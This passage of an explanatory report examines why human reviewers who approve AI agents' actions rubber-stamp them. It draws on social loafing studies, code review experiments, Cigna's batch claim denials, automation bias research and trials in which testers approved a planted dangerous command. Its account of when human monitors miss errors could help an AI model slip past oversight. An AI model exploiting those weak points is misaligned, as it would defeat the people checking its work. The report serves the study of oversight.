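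Converting d to t requires knowing how much reviewers differ. Suppose lone reviewers catch 70% of errors on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A d of 0.44 would lower the average to 65.6%, and if that drop occurred when a second person joined, t would be about 0.09. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the same d would lower the average to 61.2%, and t would be about 0.19.

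The overall average combines very different situations:

| Situation | d |
|---|---|
| All studies | 0.44 |
| Only individual work could be evaluated | 0.59 |
| Both individual and pooled work could be evaluated | 0.08 |
| Contributions were redundant (two categories) | 0.49 and 0.44 |
| Contributions were unique | 0.03 |

The gap between 0.59 and 0.08 suggests that many experiments measured the effect of becoming anonymous along with the effect of joining a group. People working alone knew that the experimenter could judge them, but they no longer expected this when their work was pooled. When people expected to be judged in both situations, there was little loafing.

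The estimate of d = 0.03 is the most relevant to separate slices, because these participants each contributed a distinct part to a shared result. If the thought that "my part hardly matters" regularly reduced effort, d should have been clearly above zero. But the estimate rests on only eight comparisons. If each had about 60 participants, the margin of error would be roughly ±0.18, so a small loss of effort like the one in the Navy-funded anagram task is still possible. The studies with unique contributions may also have differed from the others in other ways, such as task difficulty.

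The evidence therefore suggests that t is close to zero for a typical slice, with one reviewer per item and some individual evaluation, but it does not show that t stays near zero in teams with hundreds of members.

### The Collective Effort Model

Karau and Williams proposed the Collective Effort Model to explain when people loaf. It starts with what a person expects to achieve by trying harder, rather than with the number of people, as Latané's law does. It belongs to a family of theories that treat motivation as the product of expectancy (whether effort improves performance), instrumentality (whether performance affects the outcome) and value (how much the person cares about the outcome, after subtracting the downsides of achieving it).

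When people work in a group, instrumentality has three parts: the individual's performance must affect the group's performance, the group's performance must affect the group's outcome, and the group's outcome must affect the individual. The table applies the model to an insurance employee with a separate slice.

| Link | Question for the employee | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Effort to own performance | If I read the invoice, am I more likely to catch a fault? | The fault isn't visible in any document I can open |
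| Own performance to team performance | If I catch more, does the team's figure improve? | I handle only one payment in 500 |
| Team performance to team outcome | If the figure improves, does anything happen? | Nobody acts on the figure |
| Team outcome to own outcome | Does what happens to the team affect me? | The reward goes into the department's budget |
| Value | Do I want that outcome enough to do the work? | The bonus is too small for the extra hour it takes |

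Because the model multiplies these factors, a low value for one can make the product small even when the others are high. Suppose the insurer pays each of its 50 employees a $500 bonus if the team meets its target for catching errors. If one employee's careful work for a month raises the chance of meeting the target by one percentage point, that work is worth $5 to the employee. If the bonus instead depends on the employee's own score on seeded items, and careful work raises the chance of earning it from 30% to 90%, the same work is worth $300.

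An employee who wants to protect customers doesn't have to rely on the team, because stopping a fraudulent payment protects the customer whatever the other 49 employees do. This is an argument for setting N at 1. An employee who cares only about the team's bonus has little influence over it, which is an argument for setting N at 50. Both arguments can be right, because employees can have different motives and one employee can have several.

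Shepperd and Taylor, in *Social Loafing and Expectancy-Value Theory*, directly tested the links involving the group. In their first experiment, 103 students worked in groups, usually of three to five, and each student listed uses for a knife. The experimenters offered some groups a prize if they finished in the top 10%. After practice rounds, they gave these groups false feedback suggesting either that the prize was within reach or that the group was falling towards the middle of the rankings. Control groups heard nothing about a prize.

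Students who believed that nobody would count their individual uses listed an average of 28.4 when the prize looked attainable, compared with 21.1 when it looked out of reach and 20.0 in the control condition. Students who expected the experimenter to count their uses averaged 28.4 both in the control condition and when the prize looked attainable, and 37.9 when it looked out of reach. That last average was not reliably higher than the other two, but Shepperd and Taylor suspect that this group had worked hard during practice to compensate for apparently weak teammates and then felt they had to keep it up.

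The second experiment, with 90 students, varied whether a good group result would lead to a reward. Some groups could win free pizza for every member by finishing in the top seven out of ten. Others had to finish in the top four out of 40 to enter a lottery with a single winner. Among students who expected no individual evaluation, the likely reward raised output from 16.1 uses in the control condition to 23.6, while the lottery left it at 16.3. Students who expected evaluation listed between 20.9 and 24.4 uses in every condition.

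These results fit the model well. People who weren't evaluated worked hard only if they thought the group would benefit, but the group's prospects mattered much less to people who were evaluated. For an employee in a team of 50, the team's bonus may be as remote as the pizza lottery, but a manager who checks individual results could still keep the employee working carefully.

The experiments are less clear about whether people felt their own contribution was too small to matter. In the first, students in the slipping groups had lost confidence in their group's chances, but they rated their own effort as just as necessary to its performance as students in the promising groups did. In the second, unevaluated students facing the lottery also said they wanted the pizza less, so their low output could be explained by the lower value they placed on the reward as well as by the weak link between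 performance and reward. Shepperd and Taylor note that the students may just have been trying to make a good impression with their answers.

In both experiments, students in all the conditions reported similar levels of effort, although some had produced far more than others. Their reports were misleading, as the bystanders' reports had been in the seizure experiment.

An objection to the Collective Effort Model is that it can explain almost anything. If an employee works hard for a remote reward, a defender of the model can say that the employee also values something else, such as duty or a colleague's respect. Shepperd and Taylor themselves observe that virtually every loafing study can be explained in these terms. Latané's law has a similar weakness when researchers choose t after seeing the results. But the model is more useful in practice because it identifies particular links that an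 operator can change, while under the law an operator can change only the number of people.

Shepperd describes two studies that show what changing those links might achieve. Brickner and colleagues (1986) asked students for their thoughts about a proposed final exam. Students working in pairs produced more thoughts when the exam was for their own university and would soon take effect than when it was for another university or would start only after they had graduated. In the other study, charities received more and larger donations when fundraisers said that even the smallest contribution would help. An employee who deals with the customers whose payments they check, or who hears that one stopped payment protected a pensioner's savings, may be less likely to think about the other 499 reviewers.

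### Team averages and later safeguards

The hardest case for separate slices is a reviewer in a large team whose manager sees only the team's average. The quadrant and anagram experiments came close to this, but they used groups of four and three respectively, and people did the tasks only briefly. A reviewer who sees the team's figure every month for years has more chance to learn that their own work barely changes it.

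Suppose each reviewer receives 20 faulty payments a month and normally stops 70% of them. In a group of three, one person who stops only 35% lowers the group's rate by almost 12 percentage points. Random variation would typically move that rate by about six points, so the drop might be noticeable. In a group of 50, the same person lowers the rate by 0.7 points, while random variation would typically move it by about 1.4, so even a careful reader of the monthly report couldn't see the effect. It is unknown whether reviewers respond to this by checking less.

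A reviewer may be the only person who approves a payment, but an auditor may examine it the following week, or the bank's software may block it. If the reviewer knows about the audit, N is 2 for that payment because the auditor could catch the same error, and the slice is no longer separate.

Latané's law and the Collective Effort Model make different predictions about such safeguards. Suppose the bank's software stops 90% of the faulty payments that reach it. In Latané's law, N counts only the people facing the manager's demand, so it stays at 1 and the law predicts that the reviewer will work as hard as before. The Collective Effort Model predicts less effort from a reviewer who cares only about preventing losses, because the software would have stopped nine out of ten of the errors the reviewer catches.

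The predictions reverse if five auditors also look at each payment but together stop only 10% of the remaining faults. With N at 6 and t at 0.14, the law predicts a 22% drop in the demand each person feels. The model predicts a much smaller drop, because the reviewer's work is still worth 90% of what it was. An experiment that varied the number of later checkers separately from how much they caught could distinguish between the law and the model.

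An audit can also make reviewers more careful if they receive its results, because it then evaluates their work as well as catching what they miss. The same weekly audit could therefore reduce effort in a department where employees only know that it exists, but increase effort where each employee receives a list of the faults they let through.

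## What pay, training and monitoring change

Most participants in these experiments were students who worked with strangers for an hour or two and had little to lose by doing badly. The insurer's employees earn a salary, learn the job over months and answer to managers who can look up each decision. Software companies offer the best evidence on whether employees like these still leave work to each other, because engineers review their colleagues' code every day and the software records the reviews.

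### Naming a reviewer at Meta

Before a change to a program goes live, another engineer normally reads it and accepts or rejects it. At Meta, engineers can ask either particular people or a whole team to review their change. One acceptance is enough for the change to proceed, so a request to a team works like a shared pool.

Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, suspected that when a review request went to a team, each member was leaving it to the others. They ran a randomized test with 12,500 code authors. For half of them, team requests went out as usual. For the other half, the software also assigned the change to one person, picked at random from the three reviewers whom Meta's recommendation system ranked highest. This cut the time in review by 11.6%, counting waiting and reading but not the time the author spent revising the change.

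To check whether named reviewers rushed, the researchers also measured how long reviewers looked at each change on screen and found no statistically significant difference (p = 0.37). One developer objected that naming a reviewer would take that person's time away from other changes, but the researchers found no significant slowdown in the changes that already had a named reviewer. Meta then extended the system to every change sent only to a team.

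This test mainly measured delay. Rigby and colleagues did not count the errors that reviewers missed, and screen time is a poor substitute because an engineer can leave a page open without reading it. They also report no estimate of how much screen time changed, so it may have fallen slightly. The test shows that naming someone gets a change reviewed sooner, but not whether the person who eventually picks up a team's request reads it less carefully.

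Diffusion of responsibility may not explain all of the delay either. The recommendation system favoured people who had spent a lot of time viewing the author's earlier changes, so it also directed the request to someone likely to understand it. Naming a random team member would have separated the two explanations. The team also stayed on the request, so the number of people who could pick it up did not fall. Latané's formula uses only that number, so it would predict no improvement. His idea of strength seems closer to what mattered, since one person now felt the demand more than the rest.

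The effect was modest compared with the seizure experiment, where students who thought they were the only listener responded 69% sooner on average than those who thought four others were listening. This may be partly because Meta's measure includes reading time, which naming a reviewer wouldn't be expected to shorten.

### Group requests at Mozilla

Kucera, Feitosa and colleagues (2026), in *Group versus Individual Review Requests*, compared review requests sent to groups with those sent to named individuals, across 66,318 changes to Mozilla's Firefox browser. A third of the changes went first to a group, 63% to named individuals and the rest to both. Nobody assigned the changes at random, so the researchers adjusted for the size of the change, the author's experience, the team and other factors.

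After these adjustments, reviewers accepted group requests about three and a half hours sooner than individual ones. The difference is statistically significant but unimportant, because the type of request accounted for only 0.04% of what the model explained.

The difference in quality was larger. Mozilla links regressions, which are bugs that break something that used to work, to the changes that caused them. About a quarter of the changes had caused a known regression. The odds of causing one were 30% lower for group requests than for individual ones, which would reduce a 25.6% chance to about 19%.

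Changes sent to a team for review had fewer regressions than changes sent to a chosen individual, the opposite of what we would expect if team members relied on their colleagues to catch errors. Extra reviewers don't explain the difference, because changes averaged 1.16 completed reviews either way. Kucera and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that team members review the changes they understand, whereas an author may choose the wrong person.

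But a regression also depends on how good the change was before anyone reviewed it. Mozilla advises newcomers to send their work to a mentor, and authors may have other reasons to send riskier changes to individuals. Kucera and colleagues checked several such differences between authors and found that none explained the result, but their model accounts for little of the variation in regressions. The study is therefore only weak evidence that group requests improve review, though it gives no sign that they make review careless.

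The results on speed seem to conflict with Meta's, but the comparisons differ. At Meta, software added a well-matched person to a team's request. At Mozilla, authors chose the named reviewers, and senior developers told the researchers that the same few experts would be overloaded without group requests. Delays from busy individuals could have offset delays from groups in which everybody waited. Some Mozilla teams also delete the group request once a member picks up the change, so nobody else spends time on it.

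These studies suggest that awkward payments at the insurer may wait longer in a shared pool, and that assigning each one to a named employee could help. They offer no evidence that employees check a payment less carefully because it came from a pool.

### From students to employees

In Karau and Williams's meta-analysis, loafing was weaker in field studies (d = 0.25) than in laboratories (d = 0.47). The assumptions that gave a t of about 0.09 for the overall average (d = 0.44) give a t of about 0.05 for field studies.

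In the six comparisons with employees, d was −0.19, so they put in slightly more effort when their work was pooled. Karau and Williams call this result hard to interpret. If each comparison had about 60 participants, the margin of error would be around ±0.21, so the true average could be zero. Employees seem to loaf less than students, but six comparisons are too few to show that pooling makes employees work harder.

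Colleagues also know one another, which may affect their effort as much as pay does. Shepperd describes a 1981 experiment by Williams at a secretarial school, in which students typed either for an individual score or for a combined group score. Students grouped with three randomly chosen students typed more slowly than those working individually, but those grouped with three friends tended to type faster.

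Barefoot and colleagues found something similar when students listed uses for an object. Students spent 10% less time on the task in a group of anonymous people than alone, but 2% more in their regular group. On the anagram task, however, students loafed in both kinds of group. Familiar colleagues therefore sometimes prevent loafing, but an operator can't rely on this.

### Pay

Paying people to turn up does not prevent loafing. The panel in Barefoot and colleagues' experiments paid students to attend weekly sessions, but they still spent less time on anagrams when only the group's score counted. Rewarding people for good results might do more to prevent it.

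In a 1989 experiment by Shepperd and Wright, students listed uses for an object, either individually or as anonymous members of a group. The experimenters told half of them that they could skip a tedious memory task and leave early if they or their group listed as many uses as their scores on an earlier creativity test suggested they could. Students in groups listed fewer uses than individuals when they had no such offer, but as many when they did, even though their contributions were still anonymous. Shepperd reports that extra credit for taking part in research had a similar effect in a 1984 study by Zaccaro.

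Money did not have this effect in Barefoot and colleagues' experiments. In the second anagram task, half of the students could win a $3 bonus. It went to the nine highest scorers when students worked individually, and to the members of the three highest-scoring groups when they worked together.

| Set of words | Time lost in groups, no bonus | Time lost in groups, with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 3% |
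| Second | 1% | 10% |

The bonus seemed to reduce loafing with one set of words and increase it with the other, and Barefoot and colleagues concluded that it had no effect overall. Bonuses also made no difference when students memorized pairs of words, but students loafed little in that task anyway.

How students could earn the reward may explain the different results better than what the reward was. Shepperd and Wright's students could earn it by reaching a target, however well other groups did. Barefoot and colleagues' students had to beat other groups, and about one in five would win, so the bonus was worth roughly 60 cents on average. In the pizza experiment by Shepperd and Taylor, students whose work nobody evaluated also worked harder for a likely reward than for an unlikely one.

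The insurer would therefore do better to offer a team bonus for reaching a realistic detection target than a prize for the best team. In a team as large as 50, though, a bonus tied to each employee's own detection rate should still have more effect.

Barefoot and colleagues' panel also did two tasks that look more like review. In one, students rated the creativity of other students' ideas. The instructions said either that they were the only judge or that their ratings would be averaged with five others'. In the other, they chose a restaurant from a table of 25 hidden facts, either alone or sharing the decision with two other people. The software recorded which facts they looked up, much as the insurer's software could record which invoices an employee opens.

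Sharing responsibility did not clearly change the ratings, and it did not reduce how much students looked up before choosing a restaurant. This is encouraging, but the table was so small that about half the students looked at everything in it. Neither task contained known errors, so the experiments can't show whether students who shared a decision would miss more errors.

### Training

Researchers have studied training mainly as a way to keep people from relying too much on machines. Such overreliance resembles social loafing, because in both cases a person skips a check that something or someone else seems to have done. But training that makes employees wary of software may not make them wary of a colleague's approval.

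Even with machines, knowledge does not always prevent over-reliance. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) describes a study of software that helps doctors make decisions, in which people with moderate knowledge of AI over-relied on the software more often than novices or experts did. If the knowledge caused the difference, a short introductory course could make the insurer's new employees less careful. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* recommends qualification standards for users, but it also concludes from a comparison of Airbus and Boeing cockpits that interface design can lead even highly trained pilots to over-rely on automation.

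Simple warnings seem to have little effect. *Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students carried out simulated flight tasks, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters warned the students with the aid that it could be wrong and told them that their other instruments were always accurate. Six times, the aid gave advice that the instruments contradicted. These students followed the bad advice an average of 3.9 times, and only one never did.

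They estimated that the aid gave correct directions 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so too much trust in the aid does not fully explain their errors. They knew it could fail and had accurate instruments in front of them, but they still acted without checking the instruments or discounted the readings.

More specific training may do better. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) compared two-person crews with individuals and found that training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. If the same holds at the insurer, training would help employees reject a payment that an AI agent wrongly recommends, but would not help them notice a problem that the agent's summary leaves out.

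Training can also make reviewers better at finding errors, which may help more than adding a second reviewer. If sharing the task reduced effort as much as it did for the Berlin pairs, a second reviewer would raise detection from 70% to only 77%, much less than training that raised a lone reviewer's detection to 90%. No study shows that training can raise detection that much, but the insurer could test both options on the same set of seeded payments.

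### What reviewers have to answer for

Monitoring has better support than training, although its effect depends on what the monitor wants. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, a review of experiments, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that people think most carefully when they know in advance that they will have to justify a decision to someone whose view they don't know, and who cares about accuracy and how they reached the decision. When people know what the other person wants to hear, they tend to say it, so a reviewer whose manager complains about delays may lean towards approval.

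In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested accountability in another flight simulation. Participants made fewer errors of omission and commission when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to identify enemies in simulated combat with an automated aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but only when they were not held accountable.

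Professionals responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated routes and made some of them accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. Pilots in either group who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often. However, the researchers made this comparison after seeing the results, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. Pilots also answer to their airlines and regulators every day, so an experimenter's request may have added little. Experienced employees at the insurer might likewise barely notice one more reminder that their work matters.

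According to Shepperd, people who expect to be evaluated produce more ideas, but the ideas can be less original. That would matter little when a reviewer is comparing an invoice with a payment, but more when the reviewer has to imagine how an AI agent's unusual plan could go wrong.

### Accuracy, speed and losses

Suppose one of the insurer's employees spends four minutes reviewing each payment and catches 70% of the faulty ones, while another spends one minute and catches 20%. Each works 100 hours a month, and 2% of payments are faulty.

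| In one month | Careful employee | Hurried employee |
|---|---|---|
| Payments cleared | 1,500 | 6,000 |
| Faulty payments received | 30 | 120 |
| Faulty payments stopped | 21 | 24 |
| Faulty payments approved | 9 | 96 |

A manager who counts payments cleared per hour would rate the hurried employee four times as highly. Counting the faulty payments each employee stops would also favour the hurried one, by 24 to 21. The manager can tell which employee is rubber-stamping only from the share of faulty payments each one stops, or the number each one approves.

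If a manager rewards speed, an employee who carefully checks an AI's payments has a reason to speed up, and having a colleague check the same payments makes that easier to justify. Monitoring that rewards speed could increase diffusion of responsibility, even if software records every decision under the employee's name.

Measuring viewing time instead would penalize the hurried employee in this example. Rigby and colleagues mention a maker of code review tools that has tracked viewing time since 2006 to find reviewers who spend too little time for the size of the change. But viewing time is easy to fake, so measuring it is most useful when employees don't know about it or have nothing to gain by faking it.

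Judging employees by the losses that reach customers depends heavily on luck, even though it looks more rigorous. A careless employee may receive no faulty payments in a given week, and a careful one may approve a forgery that nobody could have recognized. Employees who are blamed for every loss but not for delaying sound payments can also protect themselves by rejecting anything unusual.

### When monitoring prevents diffusion

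People mostly don't leave work to colleagues when each person expects someone to examine their own errors. Students with individual microphones shouted as loudly in groups as alone, and the Berlin pairs who expected individual feedback detected about as many failures each as people working alone.

The assumption fails for Meta's engineers, who were skilled and salaried. Their software recorded who accepted each change, and Meta tracked how long they looked at it. Requests to a team still took longer than requests with a named reviewer. One likely reason is that the record identifies an engineer who accepts a faulty change but doesn't single out anyone who ignores a team's request. Similarly, monitoring approvals at the insurer would not make employees pick up difficult payments from a pool.

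Tracing losses back to reviewers also works poorly when two people check the same payment. Suppose the careful and hurried employees from the table each review every payment separately and miss errors independently. Out of 100 faulty payments, the careful one misses 30 and the hurried one misses 80, but only the 24 that both miss reach customers. Both names appear on all 24, so the two employees have identical records. The hurried one's other 56 misses cause no losses to trace, because the careful one stopped those payments. To tell the two apart, the insurer would have to record each employee's verdict separately.

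## Causes of rubber-stamping that need no second reviewer

With separate records, the insurer could see that the hurried employee misses far more errors than the careful one. It couldn't conclude from this that the hurried employee was leaving the work to a colleague, because people also approve things carelessly when they decide alone. An operator who finds rubber-stamping in a team therefore has to rule out causes that also affect lone reviewers before attributing it to diffusion of responsibility.

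### Doctors who signed denials in batches

Cigna, a large American health insurer, employs doctors called medical directors to review claims before it refuses them on medical grounds. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica, 2023) describes how some of these reviews worked. Software called PxDx compared each test or treatment with the diagnoses for which Cigna considered it necessary. If they did not match, a medical director denied the claim with an electronic signature. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

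A single doctor decided each denial, and that doctor's name went on the letter to the patient. Cigna also sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. One director had denied 121,000 claims in two months and another more than 80,000. These doctors handled separate cases and their employer could identify their work, two conditions that usually reduce loafing, but the scorecards, as ProPublica describes them, measured speed.

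If a patient appealed, another doctor would look at the claim, but Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. A doctor who knew this had little reason to think that a colleague would correct a mistake. In Latané's formula, the doctors' haste looks more like the effect of a low s than of a high N, because nobody seems to have pressed them to review carefully.

Cigna disputes this account. In *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, it writes that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and only matches codes, without algorithms or artificial intelligence. Cigna also denies that medical directors have any incentive to refuse claims. In a 2025 court filing, *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, it calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code,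 the coverage policy and other basic information before signing.

Checking whether two codes match takes little time, so a fast review could still catch an error in the matching, but not one that only the patient's file would reveal. In ProPublica's main example, Cigna refused to cover a man's $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, but an outside doctor who read the man's medical record found that the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

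Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. On 31 March 2025 the judge dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits but allowed claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition, as Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports. The patients' health plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary, and the judge rejected Cigna's reading that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

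That ruling concerned whether the patients had a plausible case, and no court has yet decided whether the reviews were adequate. Two named plaintiffs remained in August 2026, when both sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Under its timetable, the two sides would argue until March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action. The trial date is 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

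### Developers who approved dangerous commands

Anthropic's trial with its coding agent is a clearer example of one person deciding alone. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one of the agent's permission requests with an obviously dangerous command, and 86% of the testers approved it.

The participants may have been less careful than they would be at work. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, and a mistake in the test environment could not damage their own projects. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it published the figures to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check. Still, none of this would make diffusion among human reviewers a likely explanation.

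In Anthropic's data on real users, people reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents but only 3% of its requests to run a command. The gap doesn't measure carelessness, because plans may deserve rejection more often, since a harmless plan can still be wrong for the job. But a developer sees far fewer plans than permission requests, which can number in the hundreds each day. Many users have stopped reviewing some commands, with 62% having switched off permission checks at some point or told the software not to ask again about a type of command.

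In both cases, one identifiable person was responsible for the decision. If the same behaviour occurred in a team of two, an observer could easily attribute it to the second person's presence.

### Errors that hardly ever appear

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have found it in X-ray reading and baggage screening. Training does not remove it. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in a 2013 study, cited in *Too Much of the Same* (2026), that newly trained airport screeners also "miss rare targets".

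In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed experiments in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. The researchers told the students beforehand what proportion of the images showed cancerous cells. When the proportion was 10%, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. As cancerous cells became more common, students missed a smaller share of them but raised more false alarms, so rarity had made them more reluctant to call a cell cancerous.

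That reluctance can be sensible. Suppose 60% of the insurer's faulty payments go to a newly changed bank account, compared with 5% of its sound ones. If half of all payments were faulty, a payment to a new account would be faulty 92% of the time. If only 2% are faulty, the figure is about 20%, so an employee who approves such a payment will be right about four times out of five. Rejecting it makes sense only if letting a faulty payment through does more than about four times as much harm as holding up a sound one. For large payments it probably does, but an employee who hears mostly from customers angry about delays may not think so.

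The employee in this example has read the payment and noticed the warning sign, so the approval is not rubber-stamping. An operator who counts only missed errors could not tell this approval from a rubber-stamped one.

Rare errors can also produce a pattern that looks like diffusion. Epping and colleagues had students judge cells alone, then combined the answers of one, three, five or seven students by majority vote. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, larger groups missed more of them, even though no student could have relied on another. This happened because the average student missed more than half of the cancerous cells, and a majority of such students will usually miss them too. If one vote for "cancerous" had been enough, larger groups would have missed fewer.

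Sequential review creates a similar problem. When the first reviewer has removed most of the faulty payments, the second sees fewer of them and may miss a larger share of those that remain for that reason alone.

Individual evaluation, which prevents much social loafing, did not prevent these misses. In a field experiment by Epping and colleagues, 290 people classified the same kind of images on a commercial platform, competing for prizes of up to $30. They received feedback on a third of the images, which counted towards their individual ranking. They received no feedback on the other two thirds, 20% of which showed cancerous cells. When 20% of the feedback images also showed cancerous cells, people who gave either a yes-or-no answer or a probability missed about 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the images without feedback.

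For some participants, half of the feedback images showed cancerous cells. In the images without feedback, where cancerous cells were as rare as before, these participants missed fewer of them but raised more false alarms. The number of people sharing each decision had not changed. The scoring may have contributed to the misses in the other condition. Participants who answered yes or no were ranked by accuracy, and someone who answered "not cancerous" every time would have scored 80% on feedback images if 20% of them showed cancerous cells.

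As the insurer's agents improve and faulty payments become rarer, its employees may become worse at spotting those that remain.

### Falling vigilance

Reviewers may also become less alert as a session goes on. Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. The automated check's block rate stayed about the same throughout.

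Boredom or tiredness could explain the decline, but so could experience. Someone who has no idea how common dangerous commands are might use Laplace's rule of succession to estimate that, after n safe requests, the chance that the next is dangerous is 1/(n + 2). That is 14% after five safe requests and 2% after 50. Rest would help a tired tester but would not change this estimate. The testers who reached their fiftieth request before the dangerous one appeared may also have been those who clicked through fastest.

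People don't always get worse at inspection as a session goes on. In the circuit board experiment by Cymek and colleagues, students who inspected alone for about 90 minutes cut their time per image from roughly 19 seconds to 11. In the last quarter of the session, they still found 85% of five particular defects, compared with about 80% of defects overall. Cymek and colleagues think practice made them faster. So an employee who speeds up during a shift has not necessarily stopped checking.

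Latané's law predicts no change over a shift if the number of sharers stays the same, but a decline during the shift could badly distort a measurement of t. If the insurer tested lone reviewers at the start of their shifts and pairs at the end, a fall from 17% to 5% would give an apparent t of about 1.8, well above the limit of 1.

### Too little time for each item

A careful employee at the insurer needs four minutes to check a payment, so they can check 15 an hour. If the software assigns 30 an hour, the employee can check half of them properly and approve the rest unread. Even a conscientious employee who catches 70% of the errors in the payments they check would then catch only 35% of all errors.

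Assigning two reviewers to the same actions can lower detection by increasing each reviewer's workload. Suppose two employees each check 15 different payments an hour. Their manager then tells both to check all 30. Each now has time to fully check only half of them, so each one's detection rate falls from 70% to 35%. This halving corresponds to a t of 1, even though neither employee relies on the other. If they choose which payments to check independently, together they catch 58% of errors, down from 70% when they split the payments.

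The effect of time pressure may be less simple in practice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's advice. In 38 of 560 assessments with AI support, or about 7%, wrong advice led an expert to abandon an estimate that had been on the correct side of a 25% threshold. Time pressure left this share about the same, but it seemed to push the experts' estimates further from the truth. Thirty-eight cases are too few to rule out an effect of time pressure on how often people accept bad advice.

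The experts could also make a rough estimate at a glance, whereas checking a payment may require opening an invoice and comparing it with a contract. When a check has steps that people can skip, time pressure is more likely to make them miss the error altogether.

### Undue reliance on a recommendation

Automation bias can mislead a reviewer even with few items, plenty of time and frequent errors. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestion was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. With wrong suggestions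 this common, the low-prevalence effect can't account for the drop.

According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey attributed automation bias to how people allocate their attention. People with several tasks give less attention to whatever the machine seems to be handling. This explanation resembles the one for the Berlin pairs, whose members monitored the chemical plant less when a partner was also monitoring it, but it doesn't require a partner.

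Newer AI systems can give explanations and sources for their recommendations, which may help or mislead a reviewer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians questions about skin conditions. The physicians answered each question unaided, then saw a language model's answer with its cited sources and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and 37 of the 46 improved.

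The physicians also judged whether each citation supported the model's answer. When the physician had initially been right and the model was wrong, the physician abandoned the correct answer in 15 of 23 decisions if at least one citation seemed supportive, and in 2 of 25 if none did. The citations may not have caused the whole difference, because physicians who found the answer convincing may also have been more inclined to see support for it. But the result suggests that a reviewer can give a source a cursory check and still approve an error.

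The measured risk depends heavily on which decisions researchers count. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians gave up a correct answer for the model's wrong one in 17 of 736 decisions, or 2.3%. But they could have made this mistake in only 48 of those decisions, which makes the rate 35%. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which wrong AI advice misled pathologists in 0.2% of all observations, including those where the AI was right. To measure rubber-stamping, the insurer needs to know what share of its agent's wrong payments reviewers approve.

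The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment committed to an answer before they saw the model's. In most approval queues, including the insurer's, employees see the agent's recommendation first and may never form their own view, which probably also makes reliance worse.

### Whether the AI counts as another sharer

If reviewers can leave work to a colleague, perhaps they can also leave it to a machine. A lone reviewer of AI decisions would then behave as if sharing the work with another person, and diffusion of responsibility would occur in every oversight queue.

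Cymek and colleagues tested this idea in 2023 with 42 students, who searched images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Everyone saw the same 320 images in four blocks of 80, so the researchers could see whether effort changed over time. Some students worked alone. The others saw images of boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected first, with red squares around the defects it had found. The squares marked every defect in the first three blocks but missed five of the 24 in the last.

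Students in both groups uncovered about 90% of each image, spent about the same time on it, and felt equally responsible for the task. But those who worked alone found 4.2 of the five defects on average, while those who followed the robot found 3.3. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students who followed the robot kept moving the mouse over the boards but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, software that records which documents an employee opens would not detect this loss of attention.

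If the robot counts as a second sharer, this 22% drop gives a t of about 0.36, close to the 0.4 for human pairs in the chemical plant. However, the result rests on only five defects. The paper also reports a p-value of .029, but its test statistic (Z = −1.83) would give about .07 in a two-sided test.

Rare errors could also explain the drop. Students working alone had 24 defects to find in every block. Those who followed the robot first saw 240 images with no unmarked defects, so they had good reason not to expect one in the last 80. An experiment could separate the two explanations by having the robot miss a few defects from the start.

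Other experiments give little support for treating a machine as a social partner. Cymek and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Onnasch and Panayotidis in which people filled gift bags alone, with another person, or with a robot. Performance did not differ between the conditions, although people tended to report less effort with the robot. *Source-Dependent Deference* summarizes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice reduced accuracy whether it was labeled as coming from a human or an AI.

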